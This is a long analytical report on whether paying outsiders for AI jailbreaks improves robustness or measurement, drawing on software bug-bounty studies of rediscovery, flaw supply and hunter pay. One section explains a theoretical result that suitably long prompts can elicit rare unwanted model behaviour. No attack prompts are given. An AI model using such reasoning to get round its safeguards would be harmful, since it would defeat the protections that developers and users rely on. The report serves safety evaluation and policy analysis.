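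Ellis and Stevens add an economic explanation of why a company might settle for appearances. Their study of software bounties, which drew on more than 40 interviews according to SIWPS, a research institute at Columbia University, describes hackers who do piecework without the security or access that employees have. They argue that a badly designed bounty can "perpetuate a world full of bugs", because cheap outside labour supports a business that releases products quickly and keeps them in "perpetual beta". The hackers' position resembles that of jailbreak participants, who earn nothing unless they succeed under rules that the company interprets. The argument about careless releases fits jailbreak bounties less well, since Anthropic's 2024 and May 2025 programmes tested safeguards before their release.

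Moussouris has an interest here too, because her firm advises organisations on handling vulnerability reports. She told Trend Micro's *#LetsTalkSecurity* (2020) that it mostly advises against bug bounties because most organisations can't cope with the reports. In seven years as a penetration tester, hired to break into clients' systems, she saw clients make the same kinds of mistakes quarter after quarter despite being told about them. But in her slides for a talk, *Security Should Be Smarter Not Harder*, she recommends bounties for finding the bugs that remain after a company has done its own security work.

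Because this objection is about control, the natural remedy is to give some of it to someone else. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to establish AI safety bounties through a government office, along with legal protection for independent researchers. Levermore's preferred design has an independent organisation or a government define the dangerous behaviour, pay up to $1 million for demonstrating it, and publish submissions unless they are unsafe to release. A developer could also answer much of the criticism without giving up control. Moussouris suggests tracking how long an organisation takes to fix bugs of each severity and how often it has to reopen a case it thought was resolved. A developer could publish both figures for jailbreaks without revealing any prompts, and a company with a cosmetic programme would find them embarrassing.

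### Measurement: the offer shows how hard the safeguards are to break

Brundage and colleagues weren't mainly concerned with repairs. Their subject was what they called verifiable claims, meaning statements about an AI system that evidence can support or count against. They wanted people outside a company to be able to check what it said about its own products, and they valued bounties for "increasing the likelihood of claims about those systems being verified or refuted". The underlying idea, that an unclaimed reward says something about the cost of breaking a system, comes from the economics of software security. Stuart Schechter developed it in work from 2002 on, and Rainer Böhme took it up in a 2006 paper on markets for vulnerabilities. Applied to jailbreaks, the argument goes as follows:

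1. The developer makes a claim that could turn out to be false, for example that no single method will get its model to answer every question on a list.
2. The reward gives capable people a reason to prove the claim false.
3. If somebody wins, the claim is false, and the time and money the winner spent give an idea of what a break costs.
4. If enough capable people make a serious attempt and nobody wins, a break probably costs more than the reward was worth to them.
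5. Either result therefore tells people something about how hard the safeguards are to break.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't require the developer to repair anything, so it answers OpenAI's 2023 objection. Brundage and colleagues had made the same point in 2020, writing that a developer might pay for a report "even if there is no ready fix", because accurate documentation is useful to a system's users and often nobody claims that the system is fully robust.

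Duplicate reports, which an ordinary bounty doesn't use, are also valuable to someone who wants a measurement. Moussouris pointed out in her Black Hat talk that the number of duplicates may indicate how easy a flaw is to discover (Infosecurity Magazine). If ten people independently submit the same jailbreak, the tenth report doesn't help with a fix, but it is quite informative about the danger, since an attacker would probably find the method too. Levermore suggests using the frequency of each type of submission to identify the attacks that are easiest to carry out.

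Anthropic used this kind of reasoning to defend Fable 5. It reported that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, outside organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before release, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model. These were organised tests with no public reward, but the inference is the same as from an unclaimed bounty. An outsider would need to know how the hours were divided, how skilled the testers were and how earlier models had fared under similar effort to check it.

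The company's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks also accounts for effort, though in a way that makes it less useful for measuring the safeguards. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work, but it can also score zero because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential (Anthropic). That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, since a secret method is a less immediate threat. However, two jailbreaks that were equally hard to find can receive different scores because one finder kept the method confidential and the other didn't.

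Of the three arguments for bounties, secrecy most weakens the one for measurement. Brundage and colleagues warned that programmes with private submissions need explicit rules for handling them, or they "will provide little assurance", and that there might be too few bounty hunters for strong assurances in any case. A developer can still learn from a secret programme and use the result to decide whether a model is ready for release. But if the company announces only that its bounty went well, outsiders can't check the result, so they can't tell whether it is a measurement or mere reassurance.

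### Five questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and the available evidence bears on five questions.

1. **Does paying for reports use up the supply of flaws?** Moussouris credits the security expert Dan Geer with the point that buying up bugs helps only if software contains few of them (Trend Micro). The robustness view requires the supply of serious jailbreaks to be limited, or at least requires the cheap ones to run out. If the supply is practically endless, a company can pay for years without becoming much safer, as the reassurance view would lead one to expect. The measurement view is compatible with either answer, because an endless supply would show up as frequent, easy wins.

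2. **Who looks for flaws, and is the pay enough to attract them?** For robustness, a handful of outsiders who find what the staff missed may be enough. Measurement requires much more. The reward has to attract people about as capable as the attackers the developer fears, since otherwise an unclaimed prize may mean only that nobody good was interested. The reassurance view gains support if few skilled people take part, because a company can announce a bounty whether or not anyone good enters it.

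3. **Can a failure that happens only sometimes be judged and paid for fairly?** A measurement depends on a rule that would give the same verdict whoever applied it, including how often a jailbreak has to work. Someone who cares mainly about robustness can tolerate rougher judgements, provided that researchers trust the company enough to keep reporting. If borderline cases come down to the developer's discretion, that favours the reassurance view.

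4. **Do the repairs made after a report hold?** The robustness view fails if the answer is no. A repair has to stop variations on the reported method as well as the method itself, and it has to survive the release of the next model. The reassurance view is stronger if repairs are narrow or if nobody outside the company can test them. Measurement doesn't depend on repairs, but every change to the safeguards makes the last measurement less relevant.

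5. **What does it show when nobody wins the bounty?** For measurement, a null result has to be evidence that the safeguards are expensive to break, which is possible only if people know how much effort went into the attempts. On the robustness view, it gives the developer no new method to defend against. On the reassurance view, it may reflect nothing more than the participants, questions and time limit that the developer chose.

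## Does paying for reports use up the supply of flaws?

Fixing a flaw makes a system safer only if someone would otherwise have found and used it. A bounty that removes 40 of a program's 60 serious flaws leaves attackers far fewer to find. If the program has 60,000, removing 40 changes almost nothing, and attackers would probably never have found those 40. Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about which case is closer to real software. They now have enough data to narrow the disagreement, but the argument about jailbreaks still rests mostly on theory.

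### Rescorla's doubts about looking for flaws

In his 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned whether experts' efforts to find vulnerabilities were doing any measurable good.

Rescorla compared two ways a flaw can be discovered. In one, a well-meaning researcher finds it and tells the vendor, who publishes a fix. Attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement and break into machines whose owners haven't yet installed the fix, at a cost of C_pub. In the other, an attacker finds the flaw first and exploits it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices. The vendor then publishes a fix, and the public break-ins follow, again at a cost of C_pub.

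Now suppose a researcher is the first person to find a flaw. Reporting it costs C_pub for certain. Keeping quiet costs nothing if nobody finds the flaw again, but C_priv + C_pub if an attacker does. If p is the probability that an attacker rediscovers it, reporting reduces the expected harm only when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret exploitation does as much damage as public exploitation, reporting reduces total damage only if p exceeds 50%. Rescorla thought secret exploitation would usually do much less damage, because few attackers know about the flaw and heavy use would soon expose it. He doubted that an attacker's discovery was even 10% more damaging overall than a researcher's. At 10%, p would have to exceed about 91%.

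To estimate p, Rescorla looked at how quickly people find flaws in a given version of a program. If each discovery shrinks a limited pool of flaws, discoveries should become rarer over time, and the speed of the decline shows roughly how large the pool was. He used a standard software engineering model in which the discovery rate at time t is N × b × e^(−bt), where N is the initial number of flaws and b is a constant. If the rate doesn't fall, the pool is practically unlimited and p is close to zero.

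Rescorla took his data from a public vulnerability index run by NIST, the US standards agency. He examined one version each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and RedHat Linux, and could not rule out a constant rate of discovery for any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which he knew would exaggerate any decline, suggested that people find half the flaws in roughly three years. He discounted future harm by 3% a year because most people would rather suffer harm later than now. Even with the three-year estimate, reporting a flaw was then worthwhile only if an attacker's discovery would do about 12% more harm than a researcher's.

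He had chosen most of his assumptions to favour finding flaws, such as the assumption that anyone who rediscovered a flaw would be an attacker. But he left out the possibility that embarrassing reports push vendors to write better software, because he saw no good evidence for it. He also warned that his data were of poor quality and that his conclusion covered only routine discoveries of familiar kinds of flaw.

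Critics most directly attacked the assumption that any remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. In a mailing-list thread with the same title as the paper, Thor Lancelot Simon replied that, in his long experience, the bugs he found tended to be the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) answered that how often people independently rediscover bugs was an open question that had received too little study.

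### The decline in OpenBSD

Ozment (2005) made an early attempt to answer that question. In Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, he found 14 flaws that the company credited to more than one finder, just under 8% of the total. He thought this supported looking for flaws but called his results inconclusive.

The following year, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested for a decline with better data. Rescorla's source often listed only recent versions of a program as affected, which made flaws look younger than they were. Ozment and Schechter used the source code history of OpenBSD, a free operating system, to work out when each flaw had entered the code. They chose OpenBSD because its developers were unusually serious about security. If even OpenBSD had shown no decline, they reasoned, other systems presumably wouldn't either.

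Ozment and Schechter started with the version of OpenBSD released in May 1998 and followed it for seven and a half years. People reported 140 flaws, of which 87 had been there from the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the decline was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. Ozment and Schechter then tried seven models of the kind Rescorla had used, and one fitted acceptably. It implied that people had found about 68% of the original flaws, which would leave roughly 40 undiscovered. The expected gap between reports had grown from about 20 days to about 42.

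The decline was slow, though. Half of the original flaws that people eventually reported survived for at least 2.6 years, and later code added 53 more. For software that keeps changing, a bounty reduces the supply of flaws only if it removes them faster than developers add them.

A more serious problem is that Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure effort. Vulnerability reports don't record how many people were looking, for how long or how skilfully, so fewer reports could mean fewer flaws or less effort spent looking for them. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that for Mozilla the number of people committing vulnerability fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. That doesn't show whether one caused the other, but it makes a falling count harder to interpret.

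*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. As in the earlier OpenBSD study, both became less vulnerable with age, although the researchers also found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. Flaws probably do become scarcer in old code that many people have examined, but over years rather than months. Rescorla's pessimism seems to have come in large part from data that couldn't show such a slow decline.

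### How often two people find the same flaw

A falling rate of reports is only indirect evidence about p. A more direct approach is to count how often people find flaws that someone else has already found. The security technologist Bruce Schneier conjectured that when one person finds a vulnerability, "another person soon will, or recently has, found the same vulnerability." Later researchers estimated that this happens much less often.

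In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) mainly studied whether bounties were good value for money. Over three years, Google had paid 501 bounties totalling about $580,000 for flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla had paid 190 totalling about $570,000 for flaws in Firefox. The researchers judged both programmes economical compared with hiring full-time staff to find flaws. In a small part of the study, they also calculated that 4.6% of Chrome's flaws had more than one independent finder, and gave anecdotal evidence of a similar rate for Firefox.

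Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-days, which are flaws that the vendor doesn't know about. An average of 6.9 years passed between private discovery and public disclosure, according to Defense Daily's *RAND Study Finds Zero-Day Software Vulnerabilities Have A Lifespan of Almost Seven Years*. Other people found and published an average of 5.76% of the flaws over one year and less than 1% over 90 days.

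Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Except for OpenSSL, they included only flaws rated high or critical. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it before the vendor made it public, and 12.7% of the flaws met that definition. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original report.

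The largest study, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), covers 25,358 valid security reports from 2008 to 2022 for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 from 2012 to 2022 for Firefox. It separates flaws in stable versions, which the public uses, from flaws in development versions, which mostly testers use.

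| Study | Flaws examined | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 | 7.7% |
| Finifter and colleagues | Chrome | 4.6% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection of zero-days | 5.76% in a year |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome | 10.8% |
| | Firefox | 14% |
| | Android | 21.9% |
| | OpenSSL | 2 of 57 flaws |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, stable versions | 8.6% |
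| | Chromium, development versions | 4.3% |
| | Firefox, stable versions | 9.3% |
| | Firefox, development versions | 12.4% |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the variation comes from who counts as a second finder. In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues used the "duplicate" label in Chrome's bug database and reported that people rediscovered 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. CyberSecPolitics (2017), a security blog, checked the 468 Chrome records and found that most were repeat reports of the same crash from Google's own automated testing system. It estimated that about 45 were genuine rediscoveries.

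Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted the mistake within weeks and gave a provisional rate for Chrome of 6% to 9%. After checking the records by hand, they settled on 10.8%. This figure still includes flaws found by both Google's automated system and an outsider. They defended including them because attackers can use similar tools, which is reasonable, but the rate for human finders alone would be lower.

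Rediscovery rates also depend on how long flaws go unfixed. These studies mostly record rediscoveries made before a fix is published, since people have little reason to report the flaw afterwards. Chromium's developers took an average of 81 days to fix flaws in stable versions and 12 days in development versions. Stable versions also attracted 1,297 outside reporters, compared with 198 for development versions. Despite the extra time and reporters, the rediscovery rate was only twice as high for stable versions. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in stable versions are harder to find, presumably because testers had already removed many of the easy ones.

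Severity and publicity also raise the rediscovery rate. Atefi and colleagues found that people rediscovered critical flaws more often than lesser ones, perhaps because critical flaws earn more. Studying only serious flaws, as Herr and colleagues mostly did, should therefore give a higher figure. The Android data from Herr and colleagues also begin in July 2015, around the time when researchers announced Stagefright, a flaw that let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a message. Several of the duplicates are related to Stagefright, and the announcement probably led many people to examine the same code.

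RAND's figure is low partly because Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as rediscovered only when it became public, which misses anyone who found one and kept it for later use. The browser studies miss these people too, because they record only finders who made a report. All of the rates therefore understate how often a second person finds a flaw, and the people they leave out include the attackers that a bounty is supposed to beat.

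The share of flaws that people rediscover is different from the share of reports that are duplicates. Suppose ten people report one flaw, and nine other people each report a flaw that nobody else finds. Nine of the 19 reports are duplicates, or 47%, but only one of the ten flaws has been rediscovered. In Chromium, duplicates made up about 18% of reports in an average year, roughly twice the share of flaws with a second finder. The share of reports is the more useful figure for a company deciding how many triage staff it needs, or for a researcher wondering whether a month's work will go unpaid.

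Bounty platforms see more duplicate reports than anyone else, but the best public figures come from browsers, whose bug databases anyone can read. In 2015 researchers working with HackerOne presented a simulation in which people rediscovered 9% of flaws in immature software and under 1% in mature software. Two years later they had not published a formal paper with their method and data, according to Herr and colleagues. Herr's team spoke to more than a dozen vendors and open-source projects, including Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, but could not get disclosure records from any of the major software vendors.

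### Easy flaws run out first

The pattern of rediscovery in both browsers partly reconciles Rescorla with his critics. Atefi and colleagues estimated the chance that someone rediscovers an unfixed Chromium flaw on a given day. The chance is roughly 1% on the first day and about 0.1% a month later, after which it falls very slowly. They infer that a limited pool of flaws is quick to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

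Rescorla had suggested something similar as the most likely explanation if his data really showed no decline. He wrote that some flaws might be obvious enough for people to rediscover, while the rest are so numerous that finding them doesn't noticeably reduce the supply. If so, a bounty can use up the easy flaws and make the next one harder to find without nearly exhausting the supply. That would hinder an attacker with a small budget but barely affect a government that could search for years.

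It also matters whether attackers look for the same flaws as bounty hunters. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited, so the comparison is rough. All 37 Chromium flaws affected stable versions, compared with 79% of the flaws that outsiders reported, and 71% were of high severity, compared with 45%. In Firefox, outsiders rarely reported flaws in the component that attackers exploited most often. Bounty hunters therefore spent part of their effort on flaws that attackers were less likely to use.

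### Estimating the hidden stock from overlap

Researchers can use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by tagging one catch and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next.

Suppose two teams examine the same program separately. Team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and five are on both lists. Team A has found five of B's 15, or a third. If B's list is a fair sample of all the flaws in the program, A has found about a third of the total, which must therefore be about 60:

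total ≈ (A's flaws × B's flaws) ÷ shared flaws = (20 × 15) ÷ 5 = 60

The two teams have found 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain. If they had only one flaw in common, the estimated total would be (20 × 15) ÷ 1 = 300. They would have found 34 different flaws, leaving about 266.

The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- **The stock doesn't change while the teams work.** New code adds flaws, and fixes remove them.
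- **The teams search independently.** If they use the same tools or read the same articles, they will share more flaws than chance would produce, and the estimate will be too low. If they divide the program between them, it will be too high.
- **All flaws are equally easy to find.** If some are much easier, both teams will find those, and the estimate will again be too low.
- **Somebody can tell whether two reports describe the same flaw.** Overlooked matches make the estimate too high, and false matches make it too low.

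Real software breaks the second and third assumptions, which can bias the estimate of the stock in either direction. Flaws that are hard to find make the true stock larger than the overlap implies. But Atefi and colleagues also found that Google's staff and outside hunters specialise in different flaws. Errors in handling memory buffers were the most common type in internal Chromium reports, while outsiders most often reported the use of memory that the program had already released. When two groups specialise like this, their reports overlap less, which makes the stock look larger than it is.

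The estimate is also unreliable because the lists are short. If a program had 300 flaws, two teams finding 20 and 15 at random would have none in common about 35% of the time, and the formula would then give no finite answer. If it had only 100, they would share one flaw or none about one time in seven. The figure of 300 is therefore consistent with a true total of only 100, and a more precise estimate would need much longer lists.

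### What counts as the same jailbreak

Because jailbreaks have no lines of code to compare, the size of the overlap depends heavily on how finely someone divides them.

If the two teams had instead found 20 and 15 working jailbreaks for one chatbot, the estimated total would depend on what counts as a match. If only identical wording counts, the teams probably have no jailbreaks in common, which would make the estimate infinite. If two prompts match whenever they rely on the same specific trick, there might be five matches, which would give (20 × 15) ÷ 5 = 60. If someone instead counts broad types of trick, team A might have used four types and team B three of the same four, which would give (4 × 3) ÷ 3 = 4.

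A better rule would judge duplicates by the repair, as HackerOne's does for software. The developer would train its safeguards on the first jailbreak alone and then try the second one many times. If the second no longer worked, the two would count as duplicates. The result would depend on how broadly the developer had trained its safeguards, and it might change if the jailbreaks came in the opposite order, since a repair for an elaborate method may not stop a simple one. But it would at least count the separate repairs a developer needs to make, which is the number that matters to the developer.

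Anthropic and OpenAI already have to judge whether a jailbreak method is new when they decide whom to pay, but neither has announced the rule it uses.

The assumption that the stock of flaws stays the same is also harder to meet with AI models. Ozment and Schechter could study one version of OpenBSD for seven and a half years because 61% of the final version's code was there from the start. OpenAI's bounty on GPT-5.5 lasted less than four months. A developer may replace a model before anyone can tell whether its jailbreaks are becoming rarer, and nobody knows in advance how many of them will work on the next model.

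### Whether jailbreaks can run out at all

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Yotam Wolf and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect an endless supply of flaws. They proved, under certain assumptions, that if a model has any chance of behaving in a particular way, some prompt will bring the behaviour out, and longer prompts can make it more likely. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to jailbreaks.

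The proof treats a model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved. With no prompt, the model writes like the bad one with a small probability, α. A prompt acts as evidence about which writer is at work, and each sentence that the bad writer would have been more likely to produce shifts the odds in its favour. Suppose that α is one in a million and every sentence of the prompt is twice as likely to come from the bad writer. Each sentence then doubles the odds, so 20 sentences multiply them by about a million and make the two writers about equally likely. After 30 sentences, the odds are about a thousand to one in favour of the bad writer.

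Suppose more training cuts α from one in a million to one in a billion. The length of prompt an attacker needs grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so the attacker needs only ten more sentences to get back to even odds. On this account, making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer in ordinary use does very little to stop someone who is trying to cause it.

The theorem shows that a suitable prompt exists, but not that it is easy to find. It also applies to a model without added protections. A developer can limit the length of prompts, and a separate safety classifier can block an answer even after the model has written it. The classifier can make mistakes, so these protections don't guarantee that the supply of flaws is limited, but the proof doesn't settle how hard a protected system is to break.

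The difficulty of attacking a model depends on how many attempts it takes to find a jailbreak that works, not on how many exist in principle. Suppose that one in every 100 methods an attacker tries works. If the developer's repairs block 90% of the working methods, the attacker has to try about 1,000 on average instead of 100, even if infinitely many still work. The robustness view therefore depends on repairs blocking a large proportion of the working methods, not just the ones participants submitted, and it doesn't require the supply to be finite.

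Erik Jones and colleagues developed a way to study this proportion in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A company might test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model would respond with a particular unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are much larger, and the largest one rises predictably as the number of queries grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 1,000 queries produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts and the worst of 10,000 produces it once in 1,000. Someone might then expect the worst of 100,000 to produce it once in 100. The actual method fits a curve to the extreme values, and Jones and colleagues found that it could forecast for up to a thousand times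 as many queries as they had tested.

This approach doesn't require anyone to decide which jailbreaks are the same. A developer could make the forecast before and after a round of repairs and see whether the dangerous end of the curve had moved. But the forecast assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries. Someone who studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt will do better than the forecast suggests, so the test queries would have to come from people or programs that attack the model in the same way.

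### When a report is worth paying for

Rescorla's calculation changes for a chatbot that people use over the internet. He noted in a footnote that finding flaws might be worthwhile if a vendor could fix them without disclosing them. In 2004 he doubted that this was possible for much software, because open-source projects publish their changes and attackers were rumoured to work out flaws from vendors' patches. An AI developer, however, can change a classifier on its own servers without publishing anything. Reporting a jailbreak privately then causes almost none of the break-ins that made up C_pub, which removes the case for not reporting it.

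The remaining downsides are the reward, the staff time and any harmless requests that the new safeguards block by mistake. The developer has to weigh these against the harm that the jailbreak would have caused, multiplied by the chance that a malicious person would have found it or another method that the same repair stops. If the repair stops only the submitted prompt and the supply of jailbreaks is endless, that chance is close to zero and the developer has wasted its money. A broad repair can be worthwhile even if nobody would ever have found the submitted prompt again, because it also stops other methods. This comparison doesn't apply to models that people have downloaded, since publishing a jailbreak for one would cause something very like C_pub.

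### The missing evidence on overlap

Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements of their jailbreak bounties include no count of duplicate reports, and the companies' non-disclosure agreements prevent participants from comparing methods to make their own count. Outsiders therefore can't do a study of these bounties comparable to the browser studies. They could sort by method the attacks that one of the red-teaming exercises in Feffer and colleagues' study made public, but those attacks targeted an earlier generation of models, and the people who wrote them weren't competing for a bounty.

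Without revealing any prompts, a developer could directly measure how much the jailbreaks found by separate groups overlap. It would first set a rule for when two jailbreaks count as the same. It would then give two or more groups the same questions and the same unchanged version of its safeguards, keep the groups apart, and record how many hours each one spent. It could publish how many methods each group found and how many they shared. Repeating the test after each round of repairs would show whether a new jailbreak was taking more hours to find.

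Even this would compare one group of paid testers with another. The developer would need to compare bounty submissions with jailbreaks in use to learn whether a bounty removes the ones attackers would find. Anthropic already collects reports of universal jailbreaks on public platforms and could use those. If bounty participants had submitted most of those methods before they appeared in public, the programme would be finding what attackers find. If they had submitted hardly any, that would suggest either that the supply is too large for a bounty to make much difference or that participants are looking in the wrong places.

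## Who looks for flaws, and is the pay enough to attract them?

To find the flaws that attackers would use, a bounty must attract people with similar skills. Whether they take part depends on the pay and on what else they could do with their time or with a flaw they have already found. Researchers have studied this for software, mostly with data from HackerOne. AI developers have published little about who enters their jailbreak bounties, so any answer for jailbreaks must rely heavily on the software evidence.

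### A few hunters earn much of the money

Google paid more to bug hunters in 2025 than in any earlier year. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that over 700 people received a total of over $17 million. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* gives the total more precisely as $17.1 million. According to heise online's news report *Google*, 747 people shared that money, while 660 people had shared $11.8 million the year before. The average therefore rose from about $17,900 to about $22,900. The number of recipients grew by 13% and the total by 45%, so most of the increase came from higher earnings per person.

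The average is a poor guide to what a typical hunter earns. Google's top researcher made $811,000 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek, which mentions the figure in connection with Chrome. More than 100 people shared just over $3.7 million for Chrome flaws that year, so if all of the top researcher's money came from Chrome, that person earned more than a fifth of the Chrome total. Google also paid about $2.9 million, roughly a sixth of its total for the year, for reports from four invitation-only live hacking events.

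HackerOne's figures are similarly uneven. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, report that the top 7% of hackers submit nearly 40% of the valid reports. On average, a hacker in that group submits about nine times as many as one outside it. *A Bug Bounty Perspective* (2018), a study of a platform for reporting website flaws, also found a large gap in productivity and suggests that it probably reflects differences in knowledge and in the use of automated tools.

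Bug hunting is a sideline for most hunters. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, surveyed 159 hunters, of whom 115 gave their yearly income from bounties. Ninety earned less than $30,000, including 33 who earned less than $1,000, and only 12 earned $75,000 or more. More than half of those surveyed worked on bounties for less than ten hours a week. The researchers recruited mainly by writing to people with a public bug report, so they probably missed many beginners who had found nothing. Actual incomes are therefore likely to be more unequal than those in the survey.

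A company may need more than the most prolific hunters. Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015), in *An Empirical Study Of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems*, compared HackerOne with Wooyun, then the leading Chinese platform, and found large and growing communities on both. In related work on Wooyun, members of the same Penn State group found that a growing community reported more flaws, of more kinds and in more websites, according to Dark Reading's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures*. They recommended that the industry try harder to attract newcomers, as well as reward its most prolific hunters.

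### Why hunters move to new programmes

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, explain why a company keeps needing new people to look for flaws. They studied the rewards paid by 35 public HackerOne programmes. Reports typically peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the programme's age. On that curve, a programme gets about 40% as many reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth.

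Hunters have a reason to keep searching because later flaws tend to pay more, but finding them gets harder faster than the pay rises. Within one programme, a hunter's total reward for finding k flaws grows as k^1.40, while the share of hunters who find that many shrinks as k^−1.85. A hunter with ten flaws has therefore earned about 25 times as much as a hunter with one, but is about 70 times as rare. The expected payoff is the product of the two, and it falls as k^−0.45, to roughly a third of its starting value by the tenth flaw. Across all programmes together, it rises slowly, as k^0.19, so a hunter does better by searching a little in many programmes than by searching one thoroughly.

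Maillart and colleagues suggest that each hunter finds the flaws in a programme that suit their particular skills and habits, and then has little left to find. They also found that doubling the number of hunters in a programme was associated with about 2.1 times as many flaws uncovered. This may be partly because programmes with more flaws to find attract more hunters.

Studies disagree on whether new programmes draw hunters away from existing ones. In Maillart and colleagues' data, each new public programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. Sridhar and Ng objected that companies may start programmes because existing ones are doing well, which would distort the comparison. They instead used the number of publicised data breaches over nine months to predict how many companies would start a programme. Breaches prompt companies to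 start programmes but shouldn't otherwise affect how many flaws hunters report elsewhere. Using this method and data on both public and private programmes, they found that new programmes had no significant effect on reports to existing ones.

In both studies, programmes received fewer reports as they aged. In Sridhar and Ng's data, a programme older than three quarters of the others received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than a fairly young one, a large difference when the median programme received only four.

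A jailbreak bounty may be less vulnerable to this decline. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standing programmes switch to newer models as the companies release them, so participants have something new to attack every few months. Maillart and colleagues recommend publicising major software updates to hunters for much the same reason. But they also recommend putting more effort into recruiting new people than keeping those who have already done well, and this is harder for programmes that select their participants. Maillart and colleagues warn that selection is costly and shrinks the pool. According to Sridhar and Ng, public programmes on HackerOne engage 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones, but receive about ten times as many invalid reports.

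### How much a higher reward brings in

Elasticity of supply is the percentage change in what people supply divided by the percentage change in the price. Sridhar and Ng made the first academic estimate of it for bug hunters, using HackerOne programmes that had received more than 50,000 valid reports between August 2014 and January 2020. They put it at between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme, so a company that raises its rewards by 10% can expect only 1% to 2% more valid reports.

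The estimate comes from a regression meant to separate the effect of the reward from those of the programme's age, the company's industry and the time it takes to fix flaws. In the main versions, doubling the reward adds about half a valid report a month to a programme that receives four a month. Sridhar and Ng conclude that hackers act largely for reasons other than money, and that a company with a small budget can still benefit from a bounty.

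That conclusion suits HackerOne, which employed Ng. The researchers acknowledge that they had no data on how severe the flaws were, and think this probably made hunters look less responsive to money than they are. For example, a programme that pays well for a few serious flaws would seem to get little for its money if one counts only the reports. Even their best model left about 60% of the variation in reports unexplained.

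For jailbreaks, the more important weakness is that an average doesn't show how much the most skilled people care about pay. HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that new hackers care least about price because they want exposure, while the best hackers care more because they have other opportunities. Jack Cable, one of the platform's top researchers, said Google's practice of paying established hackers a retainer plus bonuses for results appealed to him. HackerOne's chief executive, Mårten Mickos, didn't think this would leave smaller companies without talent, because hackers take two or three years to build a strong reputation and work for others in the meantime.

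At an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, OpenAI's doubling of its jailbreak reward in July 2026 would bring in only 7% to 15% more reports. But the median reward in Sridhar and Ng's data was $367, and nobody has shown that people respond similarly to a prize more than a hundred times larger. If the best attackers are much more sensitive to reward size than the average, as the programme managers believed, OpenAI may have gained much more. Outsiders could tell only if OpenAI published the number and experience of its applicants before and after the increase.

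### What hunters say they want

Akgul and colleagues asked 56 bug hunters to list what affected their decisions, had 159 hunters rate the 54 factors that emerged, and then interviewed 24 people about their reasons. They used the ratings to calculate a "worth" for each factor. The chance that a hunter rates one factor above another is the first factor's worth divided by the sum of both factors' worths.

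Money ranked first among the benefits of bug hunting, with a worth score of 0.191, followed by learning at 0.170 and enjoyment at 0.140. These scores imply that a hunter would rate money above learning only about 53% of the time. Legal protection for hackers who follow the rules ranked fourth, and altruism ranked near the bottom at 0.062. To the researchers' surprise, reputation also ranked near the bottom, though earlier work had treated it as a major motive.

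These answers are compatible with the low elasticity. Someone can care a lot about earning money and still not choose the programme with the highest rewards, because expected earnings also depend on the chance of finding a flaw. The hunters in the survey put scope first when choosing a programme, ahead of rewards. One interviewee preferred a programme that "doesn't have really huge payouts" because they knew it well and so found more bugs there. Three others looked mainly at the rewards for low and medium flaws, since they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one. But three specialists in severe flaws wanted large rewards for those and cared less about rewards for other flaws.

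A jailbreak bounty targets that last group. Someone who finds a useful but limited weakness can't count on being paid, which would put off hunters who make a living by regularly finding modest flaws.

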